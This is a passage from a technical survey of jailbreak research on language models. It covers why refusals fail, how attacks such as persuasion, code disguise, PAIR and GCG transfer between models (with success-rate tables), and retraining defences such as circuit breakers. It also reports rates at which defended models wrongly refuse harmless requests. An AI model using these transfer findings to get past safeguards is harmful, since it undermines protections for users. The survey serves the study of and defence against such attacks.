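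Some of the best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from a comparison that Chua and colleagues ran for another purpose. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful requests paired with refusals. PAIR's success rate then fell from 47% to 4.7% and persuasion's from 65.5% to 3.7%, but the code disguise's rose from 35% to 45.5%. The refusal learned from plain requests extended to other plain-language wordings but not to code. The code attack also became more successful on a Qwen model after the same training.

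Their main experiment tests the shared-mechanism argument. If attacks exploit a gap between a model's harmfulness and refusal signals, training the model to activate both together should make it more resistant. This training reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Llama from 43% to 9.2%. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples reduced it to 15.7%, so most of the gain did not require linking the two signals, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The code disguise still succeeded 29% of the time after the linked training, probably because the harmfulness signal was too weak for the training to link it to refusal.

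The context explanation accounts for effects that depend on how parts of a prompt combine. Chowdhury and colleagues divided role-play into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. The scenario and the instructions each had more effect when the other was present. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the outputs of three attention heads with their outputs without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points. Since attention brings in information from earlier text, this result links the failure to how the model handled context.

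*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gives a broader example. Fifteen role prompts changed an attack success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points, and the effect of the same persona could differ markedly between models and attacks. A simple rule that personas weaken refusal cannot account for this. But the context explanation does not predict which settings will weaken refusal and which will strengthen it, so it is harder to test than the others.

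### When the model does not recognise the harm

A model cannot separate its understanding of harm from its decision to refuse if it never recognised the harm. The code disguise is the clearest case, since Chua and colleagues found that the model's activations for disguised prompts, measured before the reply, were close to those for harmless prompts. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that when an attack gave only indirect clues to its goal, its toxic concept in Mistral 7B corresponded to no warning words. He and colleagues used probes on Llama 2 7B, which classified three of the seven attacks as safe through to the final layers.

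In these cases the model complies because it misclassifies the request as harmless. Chua and colleagues found signs of harm, though weaker ones, during replies to the code disguise, so the model may detect some of the harm in what it is writing. They consider it an unsolved problem for their method when a model classifies both the request and its own answer as harmless.

Direct changes to activations can also stop a model from recognising harm. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the harmfulness direction for the request about a bomb, the model's answer to whether the request could cause harm changed from "Certainly" to "No". This was not a jailbreak, because the model only had to judge the request. But it suggests that the two kinds of attack have more in common than the original argument allows, since both text and direct changes can act on either the recognition of harm or the refusal that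 should follow. Role-play and removing the refusal direction mainly affect refusal, whereas the code disguise also affects recognition.

The choice of defence depends on whether the model still represents the request as harmful. If it does, a developer can try to detect that representation or strengthen its effect on the reply. If it doesn't, the developer has to teach the model to recognise the harm or check for harm elsewhere, such as in the finished answer.

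If an attacker splits a harmful request into innocently worded fragments and sends them in separate sessions, the model has no harm to recognise. But this falls outside the formal definition of a jailbreak, so it does not refute a claim about how jailbreaks work.

If all the fragments are in one conversation, the model could in principle put them together and recognise the harm. There is little evidence on whether it does. Xu and colleagues tested a detector that reads activations against 13 attacks on two models. It stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the attacks, but only 32% and 46% for conversational steering. The signal of harm may be weaker when it is spread over several turns, or the detector may not have learned to recognise it in that form. Research by He and colleagues mainly covered single-turn attacks and leaves open how recognition and refusal change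 over a long conversation.

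## Which attacks carry over from one model to another

An attack transfers when an attacker develops it on one model (the source) and it also works on another (the target). Transfer matters most when the attacker has only black-box access to the target, because they can still prepare the attack on an open-weight model and then send the finished text to a commercial one.

### The transfer ratio

Xu and colleagues define the transfer ratio as

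*η* / *α*

where *α* is the attack success rate on the source and *η* is the rate on the target. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time on the source and 30% of the time on the target, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the attack works equally well on both models, and 0 means that it does not transfer at all.

The ratio can also be above 1. If 5% of an attacker's prompts succeed on the well-defended model they were developed against and 20% succeed on a weaker model, the ratio is 4, even though the attack fails on the weaker model four times out of five. The ratio is high because the weaker model is easier to jailbreak, and that model might have answered some of the requests without any attack. A transfer ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the two success rates.

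Ratios above 1 are possible because Xu and colleagues replay every prompt, including those that failed on the source model. Other researchers replay only the prompts that succeeded on the source model and report the share that also succeed on the target. That share cannot exceed 100%, and it will usually be higher than the success rate for all prompts, so the two measures are not comparable.

### Why changes to activations rarely transfer

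*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, but attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations line up. The paper proves this for a simple case in which two networks compute the same function in different ways.

The first network turns an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*), which is a list of *H* numbers, and computes its output as

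*f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*)

where *w* is a fixed list of weights. The second network uses a rotated version of the same representation, and its weights are rotated to match. The two rotations cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input.

If an attacker changes the input, both networks receive the same altered input and must again give the same output as each other, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a list of numbers *d* to the representation, the first network's output changes by *w* · *d* and the second's by *w* · (*Qd*), where *Q* is the rotation that relates the two networks' representations. These changes are generally different.

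A two-dimensional example shows how the attack fails. For some input, the first network's representation is (3, 4) and its weights are (0.6, 0.8), so its output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. In the second network, both are rotated by 90 degrees, to (4, −3) and (0.8, −0.6), so its output is also 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. An attacker can reduce the first network's output to 0 by adding (−3, −4) to its representation. Adding the same numbers to the second network's representation gives (1, −7), and the output is still 0.8 + 4.2 = 5.

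For a change of limited size, the attacker does best by moving the representation along *w*. The share of the effect that carries over is then cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between *w* and its rotated version. In the example, the angle is 90 degrees and the share is 0. With many dimensions, a random rotation nearly always leaves the two almost perpendicular. Ignoring its sign, the average share is about

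√(2 / (π*H*))

Many open models with seven or eight billion parameters have activations of *H* = 4,096 numbers, for which the formula gives √(2 / 12,868), or about 1.2% of the effect. The sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the time the remaining effect pushes the output the wrong way. The paper also gives an upper limit on the probability of strong transfer. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect survives is less than three in a billion.

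These percentages measure the effect on the output, not the share of attacks that succeed. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. For instance, two separately trained language models do not compute exactly the same function, so the perfect transfer of input attacks is also an idealization.

### Tests on images and language

The closest real equivalent to the proof is a set of ten image classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained with the same design and data, differing only in their random starting points. Alterations to the image fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were designed for, or slightly less, but alterations to the internal layers rarely fooled the others. The first layer was a partial exception, and the researchers suggest this is because the networks' representations had not yet diverged as much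 there.

The language-model experiments used attacks on the input embeddings of eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models were divided into three groups, each with activations of the same length, so that an attack found on one model could be inserted into another. The attacks made the source models more harmful but were overwhelmingly ineffective on the others. Repeating the same attack with different random choices could give a strong result or a weak one, but even the strong attacks failed to transfer. The experiments did not include changes to later layers, such as removing the refusal direction.

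Text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but two groups failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Gupta and colleagues later tested adversarial suffixes on 16 vision-language models. Suffixes developed on two of the models succeeded on the other 14 at rates from 0% to 100%, and tended to do better on models built around the same family of language model. The choice of image encoder made little difference.

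Their explanation is that these models connect an image encoder to an existing language model through a converter that turns image features into something the language model can use. An image therefore acts much like a direct change to the language model's activations, and the same image has different effects in different models because each learns its own conversion. When the researchers altered the converter's output directly, the attacks did transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) later found that ordinary image jailbreaks can also transfer under some conditions.

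### When representations line up

If this argument is right, changes to activations should transfer between models whose representations are aligned. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved versions during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Attacks on the input embeddings now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the target model as on the source.

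They compared the models' activations for the same text. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for pairs that different developers had trained independently. They also used centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs and doesn't change when the activations are rotated. Related models scored above 0.99 on this measure, but some independent pairs scored nearly as high. The models in those pairs had organised the inputs in almost the same way but in different coordinates, much like the two networks in the proof.

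*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a refusal direction from one kind of model also controls refusal in models with quite different designs, after correcting for a rotation between the models' activations. This gives an attacker little new power, because measuring the rotation requires activations from both models, and anyone who has the target's activations can compute its own refusal direction. The finding is more useful as evidence that different models represent refusal in similar ways.

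The same limit applies to any latent-space attack. Transfer can save an attacker the work of developing a new attack, but the attacker still needs access to the target model's internals, which a closed model doesn't provide.

### Similar models share jailbreaks

Text attacks transfer much better between some pairs of models than between others. To find out why, Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, about two million in all.

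To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations in each model. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs that the two models share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. Because the prompts were harmless, the score does not simply reflect whether the models refuse the same things.

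Next they tested how well a jailbreak's strength (its mean score) on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. By this measure, transfer was strong for every pair of very similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The test measures whether the same prompts work on both models, not how often they work, so a pair can show strong transfer even if one model resists most attacks.

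This correlation could have another cause, such as shared training data, so Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and made the representations within each pair more similar. Jailbreaks then transferred better in all three pairs. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text in context, and not just gaps in safety training. The intervention may have made the models alike in other ways, so it does not prove that similar representations alone improved transfer.

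Models with nearly the same training still differ in their weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied 150 models trained on 25 mixtures of data. It calculated its own version of a transfer ratio for the tenth of prompts to which one model in a pair was most vulnerable. The ratio averaged 0.99 for the most closely matched pairs, 0.93 for other pairs trained on the same mixture, and 0.92 for pairs trained on different mixtures. The most effective prompts therefore transferred almost fully, as Angell and colleagues' results would suggest, and the differences between models must lie mostly in prompts that work only some of the time.

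### Two kinds of similarity

Gupta and colleagues found that most attacks on representations do not transfer, while Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer more readily between models with similar representations. These findings are compatible because they concern different attacks and different kinds of similarity.

Rotating a model's activations does not change which prompts are close to each other. The two networks in the proof would therefore score as perfectly similar on Angell and colleagues' measure, even though a change to the activations that works on one has almost no effect on the other. A text jailbreak can carry over if the two models only group inputs in similar ways, because wording that one represents as harmless is then represented as harmless by the other. A latent-space attack also requires the models to use the same coordinates.

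| Relationship between the models | Group inputs alike | Same coordinates | Text attack | Change to activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | Yes | Nearly | Usually transfers | Often transfers |
| Same function, rotated at random | Yes | No | Transfers fully | Keeps about 1.2% of its effect at 4,096 dimensions |
| Developed independently | To varying degrees | No | Varies | Rarely transfers |

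### Which text attacks transfer best

Xu and colleagues compared how well the 13 attacks in their benchmark transfer between models. They generated prompts using four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried the prompts on three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the average results and shows which attacks use feedback from the source model to develop their prompts.

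| Attack | Success on targets | Transfer ratio | Uses feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text (LLM-Adaptive) | 43.4% | 0.46 | Yes |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 35.8% | 0.90 | No |
| Embedding in another task (ReNeLLM) | 32.3% | 0.43 | Yes |
| Conversational steering (ActorBreaker) | 30.6% | 0.62 | Yes |
| Library of strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 30.0% | 0.65 | Yes |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 28.4% | 1.34 | Yes |
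| Reordered text (Flip) | 22.9% | 1.32 | No |
| Translation (MultiJail) | 19.2% | 0.95 | No |
| Coding task (CodeAttacker) | 18.0% | 0.42 | No |
| Split and reassembled request (DrAttack) | 11.4% | 2.62 | Yes |
| Variations on ready-made prompts (GPTFuzzer) | 7.8% | 0.31 | Yes |
| Many small changes (BON) | 4.1% | 0.42 | Yes |
| Cipher (CipherChat) | 3.7% | 0.14 | No |

Persuasion kept most of its success when transferred to other models, while ciphers lost nearly all of theirs. Xu and colleagues suggest that persuasion, like embedding a request in another task, diverts a model towards something that seems harmless, and that many models share this weakness. They attribute the success of optimised text to the tendency of all language models to continue the text they are given. Optimised text had the highest success rate on the target models, but it lost more than half its effectiveness because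 it had worked so well on most of the source models.

Neither persuasion nor the cipher uses feedback from the source model, so their prompts are not tailored to it. For these attacks, the ratio mainly compares how vulnerable the two sets of models are to the same kind of text. The cipher's ratio may be low partly because the target models were too small to follow the cipher, a problem Hong and colleagues observed in another small model. The low ratio does not show that ciphers would transfer equally badly between two large models.

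The highest ratio in the table, 2.62 for split requests, belongs to an attack that succeeded on only 11.4% of attempts. Averaging the ratios can produce such a figure because one source model on which an attack almost never works can dominate the average. In the main benchmark, split requests succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49.5% of the time on DeepSeek-v3. If prompts from both then succeeded 11.4% of the time on a target, the ratios would be 4.6 and 0.23, with an average of 2.4, even though the average source rate would be 26%, more than twice the rate on the target.

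A method can also work on many models without its finished prompts transferring well. Xu and colleagues use a concentration index to measure how evenly an attack works across models. They divide the attack's success rate on each model by the sum of its rates on all the models, square the results and add them up. With ten models, the index is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. Conversational steering scored 0.11, close to the minimum, but its finished prompts had a transfer ratio of 0.62. An attacker who runs the method afresh on each model, instead of replaying a finished conversation, can adapt to that model's replies.

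### Transfer to 2026 models

Attacks developed on small open models work on some leading commercial ones. In *CoFiBreak* (2026), attacks developed on Llama 3.1 8B and replayed unchanged succeeded 13.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With ten tries, the rates rose to 52.8% and 89.9%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also reports high transfer rates from one open model to several closed ones. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model transferred well to several open models from other families, but succeeded only 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Filters around that model may have stopped some of them.

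Attacks can transfer poorly even within one model family. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) developed attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models and replayed them on the others. The attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were developed for and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the rest. Most were not very effective even on the source generation, and Angell and colleagues would expect weak jailbreaks to transfer badly.

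Transfer rates in the Gemma study also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Counting every reply that was not a refusal gave rates of 49% to 52% on Gemma 1 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. The first version of the paper reported these figures as attack success. Angell and colleagues likewise warn that lenient judges greatly overstate transfer.

Attacks that beat a well-defended model tend to transfer best. The clearest evidence comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes a public prompt injection competition. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Opus 4.5. The strength of the attacks can explain this difference, since only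 a strong attack is likely to beat a resistant model. Similarity between the models cannot explain it, because it is the same in both directions.

Prompt injections may not transfer as jailbreaks do, and results vary even among injections. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models acting as payment agents, in tests where the agents' instructions did not tell them to comply. Only 83 attacks caused at least one model to make a forbidden payment. Of these, 43 worked on a single model and none worked on more than five. *APort Vault* concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching models, but would gain no general protection.

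Skill at writing attacks can also carry over from one model to another. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that a language model trained to write prompt injections against one leading model could also attack models it had not trained against, including GPT-6 Luna. Blocking the exact text of known attacks would not stop this kind of attacker.

### Using transfer as a defence

If a jailbreak aimed at a large model also affects small ones, a defender can try each prompt on a small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. Filters that read only the prompt are fast but miss many disguised requests. Filters that also read the response catch more, but they can't run until the large model has finished its answer.

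The safeguard gives the prompt to a draft model with about 130 million parameters, which writes 20 answers that the user never sees. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard 2, then checks each answer together with the prompt. If it flags more than 15% of the answers, the system refuses the request; otherwise, the system passes the prompt to the large model.

Cai and colleagues first tested how well jailbreaks transferred from three large models to six small ones, and found that it depended heavily on the attack. Between some pairs of models, up to 88% of GCG's adversarial suffixes transferred. For prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its wording over many generations, the rate was at most 53% and usually less than 20%. But even a few unsafe drafts are a warning sign for the defence, because harmless prompts almost never produced any.

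The safeguard refuses only if more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe, which means at least four out of 20. If each draft independently had a 20% chance of being unsafe, the safeguard would catch the jailbreak about 59% of the time. At a 10% chance, that would fall to 13%. Refusing after a single unsafe draft would raise the 13% to 88%, but Cai and colleagues found that this rule also blocked more harmless prompts as the number of drafts increased.

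The better version of the safeguard missed an average of 32.4% fewer attacks than LlamaGuard 2 did when reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which is consistent with the difference in how well the two attacks transfer. The safeguard missed an average of 17.4% fewer attacks than LlamaGuard 2 did when reading the large model's full response, but the results varied widely between attacks and models, and the safeguard was sometimes worse. It took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while waiting for the full response could take more than five minutes on the researchers' hardware. All three methods handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly.

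A draft model with few safeguards of its own is useful here because it would answer even the plain request, so it may produce something harmful that the classifier can recognise. But a model this small may not understand a cipher or a long, subtle conversation. It would then write harmless nonsense, and the safeguard would let the prompt through to a large model that does understand it.

The choice of draft model may also matter. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained detectors on the outputs of one small model and tested them on those of another. The detectors worked best within a model family, and a detector trained on one model could work well on a second even when one trained on the second worked poorly on the first.

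Attackers who know about the safeguard could look for prompts that affect the large model but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they did not test such an attack. The difference in tokens mainly hinders automated searches that work token by token. A person rewording a request by hand does not need the models to share a vocabulary, and in tests by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers succeeded where automated search often failed.

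## Defences that retrain the model

Retraining changes the large model itself, whereas checking a prompt on a small draft model leaves the large model as easy to jailbreak as before. Xu and colleagues count fine-tuning among the most common kinds of defence because it adds little overhead to each request after training, although developers must repeat it for every model. Some retraining methods teach a model to refuse more kinds of request. Others act on the activations that determine whether the model refuses, or what it writes if it doesn't.

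### Refusals for rephrased requests

If a model fails because its safety training covered too few kinds of text, the obvious remedy is to train it on more kinds. A developer takes a harmful request that the model already refuses, rewrites it as a jailbreak, and trains the model to give the same refusal to the rewrite. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested this approach on five open-weight reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. For each model, they used about 100 harmful requests with rewrites in the style of PAIR, and they added 100 ordinary prompts to limit side effects.

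After retraining, attack success on new rewrites of the same kind fell from 30% to 0% on Phi-4-reasoning and from 62.6% to 18.4% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 63.2% to 51% on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Attackers that adapted to the retrained models still succeeded on 1% to 57% of requests. Retraining lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

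More training examples help less if the model learns their superficial features. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) trains reasoning models to rely less on these features. With supervised fine-tuning, its seven-billion-parameter model stopped an average of 91.7% of attacks by PAIR, TAP and GCG, compared with 82.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 97.7% and 92.7%. The paper argues that these three attacks share no surface features, so a model that resists all of them must be judging harmful intent. But the model could still depend on a shortcut that none of them exposes. In the experiments by Chua and colleagues, refusal training that worked well against PAIR and persuasion left a model more vulnerable to requests disguised as code.

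### Reasoning about safety rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes both jailbreaks and needless refusals to two features of ordinary safety training. The model must respond without time to think through difficult cases, and it must infer the rules from labelled examples instead of being shown them. The paper's method, used for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, addresses both problems by teaching the model to recall the written policy and reason about it before answering. For o3, this training had two stages and began with a reasoning model that had learned to be helpful without any safety data. In the second stage, a separate model that can read the policy rates the answers.

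In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encoded a request for help avoiding the police. In its written reasoning, the model decoded the request, identified the trick and recalled the relevant policy, and it then refused. A model that starts its reply immediately cannot work through these steps before answering.

According to OpenAI, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from this method. The model must also recognise that a rule applies before it can reason about it. When a request for dangerous technical details read like an engineering specification, o3 answered it in full.

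Smaller models seem to learn the style of safety reasoning more readily than safe behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models of up to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by stronger models, then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests that had first received an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses also had activations closer to those of the model before training, which suggests that the old behaviour remained alongside the new reasoning.

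Pathmanathan and Huang turned this into a further safeguard, which returns whichever of eight responses has activations least like the old model's. It reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets, but lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test. The choice of teacher can reduce a model's abilities far more. Their 14-billion-parameter model lost about half its general ability when it learned from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

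In a separate test of small models, *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training on safety reasoning made several attacks, including adaptive ones, less successful but did not stop them. Training on a much larger set of similar examples gave about the same result, so the paper recommends adding adversarial requests to the training data.

### Training against disturbed activations

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and train it to resist each attack. With text attacks, this takes a lot of computation, and the model may learn to resist only the attack used in training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested an existing Mistral model whose training had included GCG's adversarial suffixes. GCG succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but PAIR, a different attack, succeeded 59.9% of the time.

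Latent adversarial training attacks the activations instead. Many different prompts may disturb a model's activations in similar ways, so a model that can withstand the disturbance might also withstand prompts that nobody has written yet. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) starts with a harmful request and two possible replies, one harmful and one a refusal. An automated search finds a change to the request's activations that makes the harmful reply more likely. With this change in place, the training adjusts the weights to make the refusal more likely. It also keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to those of the original model.

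The search can change the activations only by a limited amount, so the model learns to keep refusing under moderate disturbances, though not under every possible one. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
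| Opening of the reply supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Suffix with many examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training on plain requests worked well against suffixes but had no effect on rewriting, the only semantic bypass in the table. The last column shows an improvement on every attack that still worked, but it combines latent adversarial training with similar training on the input embeddings, so their effects cannot be separated. The model's MMLU score fell modestly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand.

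*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) later found that the method concentrates refusal, with two directions accounting for about 75% of the variation in the activation differences it measured. The retrained model resisted the removal of refusal directions taken from other models better than the comparison models did, but it was more vulnerable to the removal of its own. This weakness matters for open-weight models because an attacker with the weights would use the model's own direction.

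*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different criticism, that most versions of latent adversarial training cover too narrow a range of failures. They push the model towards a fixed harmful answer or remove its refusal direction. Both methods train the model against much the same failure each time, usually direct compliance, while real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and hypothetical scenarios.

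Chen and colleagues instead search for several disturbances at once, favouring those that change later activations strongly and in different ways. They then train the model to refuse under all of them. They report that the disturbances produced a wider range of harmful answers, and that the training made three models of seven or eight billion parameters more resistant to jailbreaks.

### Circuit breakers

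A model that has learned to refuse can usually still write the harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to interrupt the answer itself. Zou and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can ask for a harmful answer in countless ways, but the model needs similar internal representations to write it each time.

The training uses two collections of text. The first contains harmful answers, with the requests removed so that they do not trigger a refusal. For these, the training penalises any remaining similarity between the old and new activations:

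max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*))

Here *h*₀ is the original model's activation, *h* is the activation of the model in training, and cos is their cosine similarity. The penalty starts at 1, when the two are identical, and reaches its minimum of 0 when they are perpendicular. By then, the model's activations no longer support the harmful answer, and the output breaks down.

The second collection contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. On these, the penalty is the distance between *h*₀ and *h*, so training keeps the activations close to their original values. The first penalty has all the weight at the start of training, and by the end the two have equal weight.

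The original results covered both text attacks and latent-space attacks:

| Attack | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Opening of the reply supplied | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Change to input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
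| Change to refusal-related activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. Wrong refusals increased more noticeably, from 2.0% to 3.4% of a set of ordinary user requests for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Protection depended on the training examples. Models trained on one category of harm resisted that category best, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other categories than training on broad ones. Zou and colleagues focused on single-turn conversations, so their results do not cover attacks that steer the model over several turns.

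A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported that a stronger attack on the input embeddings succeeded every time on both models when several responses were allowed per request. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the result does not show a weakness specific to circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler add that attacks on embeddings are mainly relevant to open-weight models.

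The retest therefore overturns the claim that circuit breakers resist changes to embeddings, but it does not affect the results for text attacks. Circuit breakers can stop many existing prompts, but not a skilled attacker who knows about them. Nasr and colleagues later achieved complete success with an attack designed specifically for circuit breakers.

### Making a rewrite look like the original

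Role-play often leaves a model's representation of harm largely intact while the model processes the request, but weakens it at the tokens just before the reply. Activation consistency training acts at those tokens. Irpan and colleagues introduced it for models that do not reason before answering, and found it slightly less effective against jailbreaks than training on the refusals themselves. Shah and colleagues expected this comparison to differ for reasoning models, because training on their outputs involves hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens per example, while activation consistency training needs only the few tokens before the reasoning starts.

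Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a rewrite of it. The chat template ends both prompts with the same fixed tokens, typically about six. At these tokens, the training minimises

Σ ‖*h*(rewrite) − *h*₀(plain)‖²

where *h*₀ is the original model's activation, *h* is the retrained model's activation, and the sum runs over every layer and every shared token. In the invented two-number example used earlier to explain the refusal direction, the plain request had the activation (9, 8) and the rephrased one had (3, 2). The penalty would be (3 − 9)² + (2 − 8)² = 72. It falls to 0 if the rephrased request also produces (9, 8), and the model then refuses both. A second penalty keeps the activations for harmless prompts close to their original values.

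The method makes the model treat a rewritten request as it already treats the plain one, without specifying what a refusal should look like. It therefore does not protect against requests that the model would answer even when asked directly.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with training on outputs, using the same pairs. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model as the attacker. The attacker had 40 attempts at each request and succeeded if any of them worked. The table shows the share of requests on which it succeeded and the defended models' MMLU scores.

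| Model | Attack success: original | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations | MMLU: original | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 80.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
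| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% | 73.5% | 70.1% |

Training on activations made every model at least as robust as training on outputs did, but it reduced ability more. MMLU scores fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points, averaging about 5, compared with an average of less than 2 for training on outputs. On GPT-OSS-20B, the score fell 5.5 points further than it did with training on outputs, with no gain in robustness.

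The adaptive attackers were also weaker than they could have been. They succeeded on 36% of requests against the version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on outputs, while a fixed set of rewrites succeeded on 51%. Better attackers might therefore raise the other figures too. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks. The method was also less effective against prompt injection, where adaptive attacks still succeeded in between 37% and nearly all of the test cases, depending on the model.

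An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests why training on activations is more robust. They replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the original models that concluded in favour of complying. Most models trained on outputs then complied with the harmful request, but those trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time. Their refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning starts, so manipulating the reasoning rarely changes it.

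### The direction that the training adds

Shah and colleagues measured what retraining had changed by subtracting the original model's activations from the retrained model's at the shared tokens and averaging the differences. This gave one direction per layer. If the defence is mainly a shift along these directions, adding the shift to the original model's activations should make that model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the retrained model's activations should undo the defence.

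Both predictions held for Qwen3-8B. At the highest strength tested, adding the shift raised the original model's refusal rate on jailbreaks from about 1% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the retrained model's rate from about 96% to 1%. Adding the shift at that strength also made the original model refuse about 21% of harmless prompts. At half that strength, the original model refused 61% of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts, so the shift does not simply make the model refuse everything.

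The 21% comes from steering the original model and is not the false-positive rate of the retrained models. Shah and colleagues do not report how often the retrained models refuse harmless requests, so the main measured drawback is the loss of MMLU accuracy.

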